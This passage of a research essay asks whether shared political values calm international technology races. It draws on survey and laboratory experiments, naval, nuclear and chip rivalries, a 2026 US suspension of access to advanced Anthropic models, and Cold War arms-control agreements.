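|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| **United States** | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Tomz and Weeks also asked people what they expected to happen and whether an attack would be wrong. People saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less of a threat and had more moral objections to attacking one. Each accounted for roughly 30% of the effect. Beliefs about how much an attack would hurt their own country or whether it would work accounted for little. The rest has no clear explanation. These estimates are less reliable than the main result because Tomz and Weeks could randomly assign the type of government but not people's beliefs about it.

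Americans' reluctance to attack democracies may come partly from shared identity rather than shared political values. *Separate but Unequal* suggests that Americans who read the word "democracy" assume the country is mostly white. Its experiments told some people only about a country's political system and others about its racial make-up as well. Assumptions about race explained much of the difference in people's willingness to attack democracies and non-democracies, and the reluctance to attack democracies was concentrated among people who strongly preferred their own ethnic group.

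Mark Bell and Kai Quek found in 2018 that people in China were also more reluctant to attack democracies than autocracies. China is not a democracy, so a shared political system doesn't explain their reluctance. They may have thought democracies less dangerous. But in another experiment, in Brazil and China, Chinese respondents did not distinguish between democracies and other countries once the analysis accounted for UN approval of the attack. In both countries, respondents gave more weight to UN approval, and so to a norm about when force is legitimate, than to the target's political system.

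### Cooperation and contests in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of group membership from those of power, alliances and history. In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined more than 200 results on whether people cooperate more with members of their own group. They found that people do, but only somewhat, with an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person paired with a member of their own group would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person paired with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if group membership had no effect.

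People favored members of their own group more in games where each player's earnings depended on the other's choice than in games where one player gave money away. That suggests they cooperate with their group partly because they expect cooperation in return, and not only because they like its members. Such an expectation is closer to trust than to shared values.

People also seem to favour insiders more than they want to hurt outsiders. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in most of the world's regions, and its participants trusted outsiders slightly more than strangers they knew nothing about. They cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when they had a reputation to protect. Governments can create this pressure by making each other's actions visible, without first becoming more similar.

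A contest in which both sides spend money to win a prize, and neither gets its spending back, is more like a race between rivals than giving money to a partner is. Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2016), in *Identity and Group Conflict*, ran such a contest with 216 students at the University of East Anglia. Teams of three white students competed against teams of three East Asian students over 20 rounds. In each round, every student had 60 tokens and chose how many to spend to help the team win. A team's chance of winning was its share of all the tokens spent, and each member of the winning team got 40 tokens.

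Under the V/4 rule from the earlier spending example, each team should have spent 10 tokens, but the students spent several times that in every version of the experiment.

| What the students knew | Average team spending per round |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about who was in either team** | 34.9 |
| **Their team was "green" and the other "blue", or the reverse** | 38.0 |
| **The other team was of a different race** | 46.0 |

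The colour labels had no significant effect. Telling students about race raised spending by 32%, mostly because women in both groups spent more. Each team won half the time on average, so its three members could expect a combined prize of 60 tokens. After spending, a team kept about 25 tokens per round when nobody knew about race and 14 when everybody did. If neither team had spent anything, each would have kept all 60.

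The 32% increase is uncertain because each version had only 12 pairs of teams, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues also can't tell whether students spent more to help their own team or to beat the other one. If they mainly wanted to help their own team, loyalty made this contest more wasteful, although it makes people kinder in most experiments. A similar mechanism might make strongly patriotic citizens more willing to pay for a technology race.

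The two teams were also of different races in every version, so the experiment shows what happens when people learn that their rivals are different, but not whether they would have spent less on beating people like themselves.

Other experiments suggest that identity has a weak effect on how much people spend in contests. Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, ran one-on-one contests with British and immigrant players and found that drawing attention to who was an immigrant did not raise overall spending. In *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025) had some students compete against a computer that replayed the choices of earlier players, who had already been paid and could lose nothing more. Students spent about as much as they did against live opponents. If they had been spending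 out of dislike for the other side, they should have spent less when their spending could not hurt anyone.

In a 2016 paper, Surajeet Chakravarty and colleagues tested shared identity more directly, in an experiment with 516 Hindu and Muslim villagers in West Bengal. Some pairs shared a religion and others did not. Sharing a religion made a small difference to how much Hindus spent in a contest, and no significant difference to how much Muslims spent. The same team had found clear effects of religious identity in prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt games. They concluded that identity may affect cooperation more than conflict.

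In another experiment from 2016, Shakun Mago and colleagues showed contestants photographs of their opponents, and the contestants spent less trying to win. The photographs made opponents less anonymous but did not show that they shared any values or belonged to the same group. These experiments show that shared identity makes people more generous and trusting, but there is little evidence that it makes them spend less to win.

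None of these experiments directly varies people's values. White and East Asian students at a British university might agree on most political questions, while two Hindus from the same village might disagree on them.

### Does talk of a race with China change minds?

If Americans dislike cooperating with China because its values differ from theirs, reminding them of what the two countries have in common might make them more willing. The Centre for the Governance of AI tried this in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported the following year in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some respondents read a news story in which an American official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third group read a similar warning along with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all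 people.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, cutting agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The nationalist story and Hawking's appeal to common humanity did little. This is weak evidence that shared danger persuades people and shared identity does not, because the Hawking story described the same danger as Musk's warning, and one effect among six comparisons (three stories and two policies) could be luck. People did not see the two policies as opposites, which may be the more useful finding. Among those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military investment.

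In a GovAI survey, Americans thought cooperation with China was most likely on making AI follow human values, putting the chance at 48% on average. They thought it least likely on preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties, the issue where the two political systems differ most, but still put the chance at 40%. They answered before ChatGPT existed, and relations with China have worsened since the survey.

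More recent polls mostly ask people to choose between safety and staying ahead, and the answers vary with the wording. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that a Politico poll in September found Americans split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, even though 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Since Americans of both parties face the same China, their disagreement must come from something else, such as how much they trust regulators.

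The rival's actions can also change people's answers. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them. A security dilemma would produce this kind of shift, since people could change their answers because of the rival's weapons without learning anything new about its values.

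Some of the enthusiasm for American leadership in AI may have little to do with China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, after allowing for age, sex and education. They may think that AI is valuable and want their country to have the best of it, which is a private prize in the terms of the race models.

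Talk of a race may also make people more hostile to each other's technology. In a survey experiment, Cheng (2026) found that warnings about threats to the nation's technology made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. People who feel that way might also be less willing to accept a rival's victory, which would raise enmity (e) in the race models. However, disliking a foreign AI system is very different from fearing a foreign government.

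To find out whether values or friendship matters more, researchers need to vary them separately, as Zhang and Zu do in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*. They ask respondents whether the government should encourage or restrict a foreign technology, and vary whether the country that owns it is a friend or a competitor and whether that country is a democracy. Their pilot had only 199 American respondents, too few to separate the two effects reliably, but they plan to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China.

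People in many countries want similar things from AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that the public generally preferred safety to faster innovation, especially people who thought AI was risky. But people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, whereas Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States have the most to lose from binding themselves, and their publics were the least enthusiastic about international rules, even though only the United States is a democracy.

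### From war to technology

The evidence on war is strong but only partly relevant to technology. A war between two democracies would require a decision that kills people and that voters would notice, whereas a technology race requires only budgets, subsidies and long hours in the laboratory. Governments compete in these ways even with friendly states, and no one calls it an attack.

The headline figures from Tomz and Weeks would probably overstate how much shared democracy reduces support for racing. Support for bombing a country was 11 to 13 points lower when it was a democracy, but part of that reluctance was moral, and few people think it is immoral to build a better product than another democracy. Only the part explained by perceived threat would clearly carry over to a race. That part is roughly 30% of the effect, or about three to four points. The unexplained part might carry over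 too, so this is not an upper limit.

Fear of attack matters more for some technologies than for others. When governments are confident they will never fight each other, the military advantage of winning a technology race matters less to them, but profit and rank still matter. The democratic peace is therefore a good reason to expect shared politics to calm a race over AI weapons, but a much weaker reason to expect it to calm a race to sell the best AI model. For example, American and European governments have argued over aircraft subsidies for decades without preparing for war with each other.

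Laboratory contests are more like a commercial race, but the students at East Anglia earned only about £16 each. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or make losing to an outsider feel worse. The students spent more than three times the predicted amount even when they knew nothing about their opponents, which is perhaps the most transferable result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also traces unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour, not only to a taste for risk. If people compete this hard against anonymous strangers, shared values have to overcome a desire to win that does not depend on disliking the opponent.

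## What happened when friendly countries competed over technology?

When friendly countries become rivals, their values stay much the same for years while the competition starts, worsens and ends, so something other than values must explain at least these changes. Four such rivalries are well documented: Britain and the United States over warships and then over the atomic bomb, the United States and Japan over computer chips, and the Soviet Union and China over nuclear weapons. They are not a random sample, since historians write more about friendly countries that quarrelled than about those that never competed.

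### Warships, 1916–1930

In 1916 Britain was using the world's largest navy to stop neutral ships from trading with Germany, and it had blacklisted more than 80 American companies for dealing with its enemies. "Let us build a navy bigger than hers and do what we please," President Woodrow Wilson told an adviser that September. Congress had just authorised ten battleships, six battlecruisers and about 140 smaller ships.

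The United States joined the war on Britain's side in 1917 and put off most of the big ships, because it needed destroyers to fight German submarines. Having a common enemy paused the race, but it resumed once Germany had lost, though both countries were democracies throughout. Wilson asked Congress for a second building programme as large as the first, and British and American admirals argued so bitterly at the 1919 peace conference that the quarrel became known as the naval battle of Paris. Wilson gave up the second programme in return for British support on the League of Nations, but work on the 1916 ships went on. In 1921 Britain ordered four battlecruisers larger than any warship afloat.

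The two governments were competing for status and for control of sea trade in any future war. Neither feared that the other would impose its political system. In the terms of the race models, nearly all of the prize was private.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total tonnage of these ships and of aircraft carriers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on smaller ships.

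| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships and battlecruisers (1922)** | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 5 : 5 : 3 |
| **Aircraft carriers (1922)** | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 5 : 5 : 3 |
| **Cruisers (1930)** | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 | 4.8 : 5 : 3.1 |
| **Destroyers (1930)** | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 5 : 5 : 3.5 |
| **Submarines (1930)** | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 5 : 5 : 5 |

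Money was the main reason for the 1922 treaty. Congress was reluctant to pay to finish the 1916 ships, and Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion. Cheating was also difficult, because battleships took years to build and foreigners could watch the shipyards. Japan, where the emperor's advisers and the armed forces still held much of the power, accepted the same treaty. It wanted a higher ratio, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for three fifths.

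Friendship may have made naval equality easier for Britain to accept. In 1912 the British navy had aimed for 60% more modern battleships than Germany, and Britain never offered Germany equality. Ten years later it agreed to equality with the United States. Comparing the two cases comes close to testing whether shared values matter, but the German fleet was a few hundred miles from the English coast and the American fleet was 3,000 miles away. Britain was also much poorer in 1922 than in 1912, and it would probably have lost a building race against the Americans.

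The 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the three navies began to compete in cruisers instead. They met in Geneva in 1927 to stop this. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to protect trade routes across its empire, 15 of them of 10,000 tons and the rest of 7,500 tons, for a total of 562,500 tons. The Americans wanted a limit of at most 400,000 tons. They also wanted the freedom to build mainly large cruisers, since they had few overseas bases and their ships had to sail farther. The conference failed after six weeks.

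Some of the British resistance came from fear of American power. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, told the cabinet, "We do not wish to put ourselves in the power of the United States." He worried that the Americans might one day give Britain orders about India, Egypt or Canada. Churchill's mother was American and he admired the country, but he wanted Britain to decide for itself. There was also commercial opposition from American shipbuilders, who paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to campaign against an agreement in Geneva.

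Three years later the London conference succeeded. Ramsay MacDonald, the new British prime minister, reduced Britain's requirement from 70 cruisers to 50, and President Herbert Hoover accepted 18 large cruisers although his admirals wanted 21. The two governments had also prepared for months, and the Depression had begun. Britain and America were as democratic in 1927 as in 1930, so their political systems can't explain why one conference failed and the other succeeded. The leaders' own values might be part of the explanation, because MacDonald and Hoover both cared more about disarmament than their predecessors.

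In May 1930, a month after the London treaty, the American secretaries of war and the navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for fighting the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Military staffs plan for many wars they don't expect, so this is weak evidence of hostility. It does show that American officials still considered war with Britain possible, despite the treaty and a common language.

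### The atomic bomb, 1941–1958

In the summer of 1941, British scientists knew more than Americans about how to build an atomic bomb. When President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project that October, the British were slow to respond because they thought they were ahead and worried about security on the American side. By the end of 1942, the Americans had overtaken them. Britain now wanted to share, but the Americans began to withhold information, partly because they suspected that Britain wanted it for a postwar nuclear power industry. Each country was more willing to share when it was behind, even though they were fighting Hitler together.

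Roosevelt and Churchill settled the quarrel in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. About 20 scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue "full collaboration" after the defeat of Japan.

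The wartime partnership between the United States and Britain on nuclear weapons broke down soon after the war. Roosevelt died in 1945, and the agreements were so secret that most members of Congress had never heard of them. Support for secrecy grew after the arrest of a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, and in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement. If he was right, the executive branch's secrecy toward Congress damaged the partnership as much as any conflict of interest between the two countries.

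Britain then built its own bomb. According to an official who was present, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain had to have one "whatever it costs", with a "bloody Union Jack" on top. He said he did not want any successor lectured by an American secretary of state as he had just been. In *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), the official historian Margaret Gowing describes the decision as "fundamentalist and almost instinctive", based on a belief about what a great power must have. It was also a precaution against Soviet attack when Britain had no guarantee of American protection.

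The Americans already had the bomb, so Britain's programme was less a race than an expensive duplication. But Britain also took risks to impress its friend. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and then hurried to build a hydrogen bomb, partly to persuade the Americans to share again. To supply the programme, managers at Windscale, in north-west England, pushed their reactors hard, and in October 1957 one caught fire and spread radioactive material over the countryside. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, published only a summary of the report on the fire because he feared the full version would shake American confidence in Britain. Emery-Xu and colleagues may be right that the United States would have taken fewer risks racing Britain than racing Germany, but Britain was not careful despite the friendship.

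The Americans resumed the exchange in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, days before the Windscale fire, and Britain had exploded a true hydrogen bomb a month after the fire. Congress then amended the law to allow the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress". Only Britain qualified. France was also a democracy and a NATO ally, but it had not yet tested a bomb. The Americans would hardly have given designs to a country they distrusted, however advanced it was, so friendship was probably necessary. But Britain had been just as friendly in 1946, and it had more to offer by 1958.

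### Memory chips in the 1980s

In the late 1970s American companies sold more than half of the world's semiconductors, and Japanese companies less than 30%. By 1988 the Japanese share was about half and the American share about 37%. The change was greater in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, where Japanese companies had about 80% of the market by 1987. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making DRAM in 1985. From 1976 the Japanese government had paid part of the cost of a joint research project by five leading firms.

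Japan was a democracy defended by American troops, but Americans still treated its success as a threat. When the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild, a Californian chipmaker, cabinet members objected on national security grounds, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to the French-controlled company Schlumberger, so foreign ownership alone does not explain the objection. In a 1989 Harris poll for *Business Week*, 68% of Americans said Japan's economy was a greater threat than the Soviet military, while 22% said the opposite.

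The United States and Japan competed over memory chips mostly for profits, jobs and market share. The Pentagon also worried about relying on imported chips for American weapons, but officials in Washington did not think Japan would use a lead in memory chips to attack the United States.

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement in which Japan promised to stop its companies from dumping chips, or selling them abroad for less than they cost to make. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government also said it expected foreign companies' share of its chip market to rise from about 9% to slightly more than 20% within five years. The Americans soon decided that Japan was not complying, and in April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including televisions and power tools. The foreign share did not pass 20% until the end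 of 1992.

American computer makers bore some of the cost of this settlement when memory prices rose sharply in 1988. Most American companies had already left the DRAM business, so much of the gain went to Japanese producers and to Samsung in South Korea. By 1993 Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world, and American companies again led the overall chip market, largely because they were strong in more profitable chips such as processors.

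Japan probably accepted an agreement it disliked because it relied on American protection and customers. Shared values may have helped limit the dispute to tariffs and market shares, as the evidence on war between democracies suggests. But they did not make the two sides trust each other. The agreement worked, as far as it did, because the Americans tracked chip sales and punished Japan when the numbers were too low.

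### The Soviet Union and China, 1957–1960

Democracies may be a special case, so a partnership between two communist states is a useful check. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, along with missiles and the data to make its own. Nikita Khrushchev had just survived an attempt to remove him as Soviet leader and wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow.

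Mao came to Moscow that November and alarmed his hosts by saying that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity but would leave the whole world socialist. The following summer he shelled islands held by Taiwan without consulting Khrushchev, though the United States might have retaliated against both China and the Soviet Union. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that a sample bomb was packed and ready to go when he decided not to send it. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China that it would not get the bomb, explaining that sending one could disrupt test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. A year later Khrushchev withdrew all of the nearly 1,400 Soviet experts working in China.

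China called its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and tested a bomb in October 1964. Like Britain, it had built its own bomb after its ally refused to share the technology. Britain and the United States reconciled, but in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

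China and the Soviet Union shared an ideology and an enemy, but still fell out. Lorenz Lüthi argues in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008) that ideology was the main cause. Mao thought Khrushchev had betrayed communism by criticising Stalin and seeking to live in peace with the West. If Lüthi is right, the case provides little evidence about the effects of shared values, because the two leaders no longer agreed on what communism required.

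Stephen Walt gives a different explanation in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Some ideologies call for a single movement under a single leader, and states that share such an ideology will compete to lead it. Communism was one such ideology, and Soviet and Chinese leaders each wanted to lead the movement. Walt argues that Arab nationalism was another. Liberal democracy is different because an American president does not need the British prime minister to accept American views on how to run a democracy.

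### How the races began and how they ended

| Rivals | What was at stake | What ended the contest | What shared values did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain and the US, warships** | Control of sea trade, rank | Cost, British debt, leaders who overruled their admirals | Probably made equality easier to accept |
| **Britain and the US, atomic bomb** | Secrets, independence, rank | Britain's own success and fear of the Soviet Union | Did not prevent the break, but helped to repair it |
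| **The US and Japan, chips** | Market share, profit, security of supply | American tariffs, then changes in the market | May have kept the dispute commercial |
| **The Soviet Union and China, nuclear weapons** | The bomb, leadership of world communism | No settlement in the 1960s | Gave the two a leadership to fight over |

Shared values did not prevent any of these four contests, but because these are all contests that did start, they can't show how many others shared values prevented. Shared values may have prevented one in Canada's case. Canada had uranium and scientists who had worked on the wartime bomb project, but its government decided in 1945 not to build a bomb. It trusted its allies not to threaten it, although it could also rely on the United States to defend it whatever the two countries thought of each other's politics.

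There is better evidence that friendship helped to settle contests. In the assurance game, a side needs less confidence in its rival if holding back alone would do it little harm. If the Americans had secretly built two extra battleships in the 1920s, Britain would have lost some prestige, but if Germany had done so before 1914, it might have been able to cut off Britain's food. Britain could therefore risk trusting an American promise, which it could not have done with a German one.

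The Geneva conference failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on how many cruisers each should have, not because either expected the other to cheat. The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt leave this problem out, since they include only one way to cooperate. Rivals who trust each other completely still have to divide the prize, and shared values help little with that if both want the larger part. Japan's part in both naval treaties also suggests that countries can reach a settlement without having close values. Agreements between ideological enemies are a harder test of that possibility.

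### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government treated friendly countries much as Congress had in 1946. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and is meant for the public. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a British hospital, just as it did to serve a Chinese intelligence agency. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

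Officials feared that people could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) and use them for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before Fable 5 came out, as British scientists had helped at Los Alamos. Even so, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026). DW also reported that Britain asked and the Americans refused (*US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026), though the prime minister's spokesman denied making any request (vc.ru, *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, 2026). The European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn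 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A licence requirement would have let the government approve British or Canadian users first, but the government never gave users in friendly countries as a group priority over everyone else.

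The suspension is weaker evidence than the atomic cut-off about how the United States treats its friends, because it lasted 18 days rather than 12 years and officials were reacting to a particular flaw. But the reaction abroad was similar. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be doing something wrong if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, DW reports. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the embargo "brands allies as adversaries, moving them to do the same."

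Europeans may not be able to follow Bevin's example. Britain needed six years and a few thousand skilled people to build a bomb, but Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States, according to an estimate by the German economist Clemens Fuest quoted by DW. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint European investment modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data centre investments and credible trade threats. The chip dispute partly supports Röttger, because bargaining power influenced its outcome more than goodwill did.

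At the G7 summit in mid-June, leaders also considered a more selective arrangement, a "trusted partners" scheme to give non-American countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. But in September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain and the United States also share intelligence and nuclear technology, which suggests that shared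 values are not enough to secure access to AI.

### Who gets into Pax Silica?

The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Its membership shows what the American government looks for in a partner. The members should be democracies if it chose them for their values, or countries with ore, factories, money or electricity if it chose them for their usefulness.

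American officials have described the coalition in both ways. The Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that when India joined in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the coalition, spoke of "free people" joining forces, while the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, called it a coalition of capabilities. By June the members included Japan, Germany, Britain and the EU, but also Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights, rates the last three as not free.

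All three countries are useful. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium, Qatar produces a large share of the helium that chip factories use, and the UAE has money and cheap energy for data centres. Most members are democracies, but that is weak evidence that the Americans chose them for their values, because most countries with advanced industries are democracies. Cases where values and usefulness conflict are more informative, and in those the Americans chose usefulness.

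Usefulness alone does not explain the list either, because China processes most of the world's rare earths and would be the most useful member, but the coalition exists largely to reduce dependence on it. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is not on The National's list, probably because few governments recognise it as a state. The members share an interest in supplies that China cannot cut off. On 15 November ten participants, including Qatar and the UAE, signed a declaration as countries "joined by our shared interest" in sovereignty, security and prosperity, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

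Membership has not created much trust. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the United States was still withholding its best models from the EU and several European governments when they joined in June. Singapore, an early member, also signed the November declaration. The next day the Commerce Department filed a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, because it feared buyers there would pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so an American company in Singapore can get chips more easily than a Singaporean one.

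## How did ideological enemies agree to limit dangerous technologies?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders each thought the other side's political system was unjust, and each armed the other's opponents around the world. They still made three agreements to limit nuclear weapons in less than ten years. In 1972 they also signed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

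| Agreement | Shared interest | Means of checking | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test ban (1963)** | Less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers | Each side's own detectors | Underground tests |
| **Non-proliferation treaty (1968)** | Fewer new nuclear powers | International inspectors in countries without the bomb | The arsenals of countries that had it |
| **Limits on missiles and missile defence (1972)** | Lower costs, less reason to strike first | Satellites | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |
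| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | No man-made epidemics | None | Research and defensive work |

### Three nuclear agreements

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. Because fallout crosses borders, even a Soviet leader who cared nothing for Americans had a reason to want fewer American tests.

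The United States and the Soviet Union spent eight years arguing about how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Distant instruments could detect a test in the air, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides agreed on a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. New American tests then showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev would allow only three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

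In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators stopped trying to ban underground nuclear tests and banned all others. This removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and they finished the treaty in less than two weeks. Khrushchev had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in 1961, just after resuming them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Soviet values were much the same two years later, but both sides had since finished large series of tests, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. Khrushchev had also quarrelled openly with China, which was close to testing a bomb.

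The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did more for public health than for disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after the treaty than before. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

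To limit that spread, countries without the bomb promised in the 1968 treaty not to get one, and countries with it promised not to help them. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. American officials had been planning a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which would have given West Germany a share in the weapons. They dropped the plan partly to get the treaty. The treaty required countries without the bomb to admit international inspectors to their nuclear plants, but neither superpower had to admit any. The existing nuclear powers promised only to negotiate about disarmament in good faith. India refused to sign partly because the leaders of the race had agreed to keep others out of it.

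In May 1972 President Richard Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both sides had reason to limit defences, because a country that builds missile defences encourages its rival to build more missiles to get past them. Defences could also tempt their owner to strike first, since they would then only have to stop the missiles the rival had left. Both sides used satellites to check for violations and promised not to interfere with each other's.

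The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit arms without either giving up trying to get ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, which the agreements allowed, and added thousands of warheads over the next decade.

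These agreements show that rivals can limit dangerous technologies without sharing values. Sceptics reply that the limits mattered little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The three agreements partly support this view, since each left unrestricted something that both sides badly wanted. Missile defence is a counterexample, because both countries agreed not to build nationwide defences even though the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow and the United States was building one to protect its missile bases.

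### The biological weapons ban

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed an international ban. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then cut the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The final convention forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Its preamble says that using them would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", so the two enemies formally endorsed the same moral norm.

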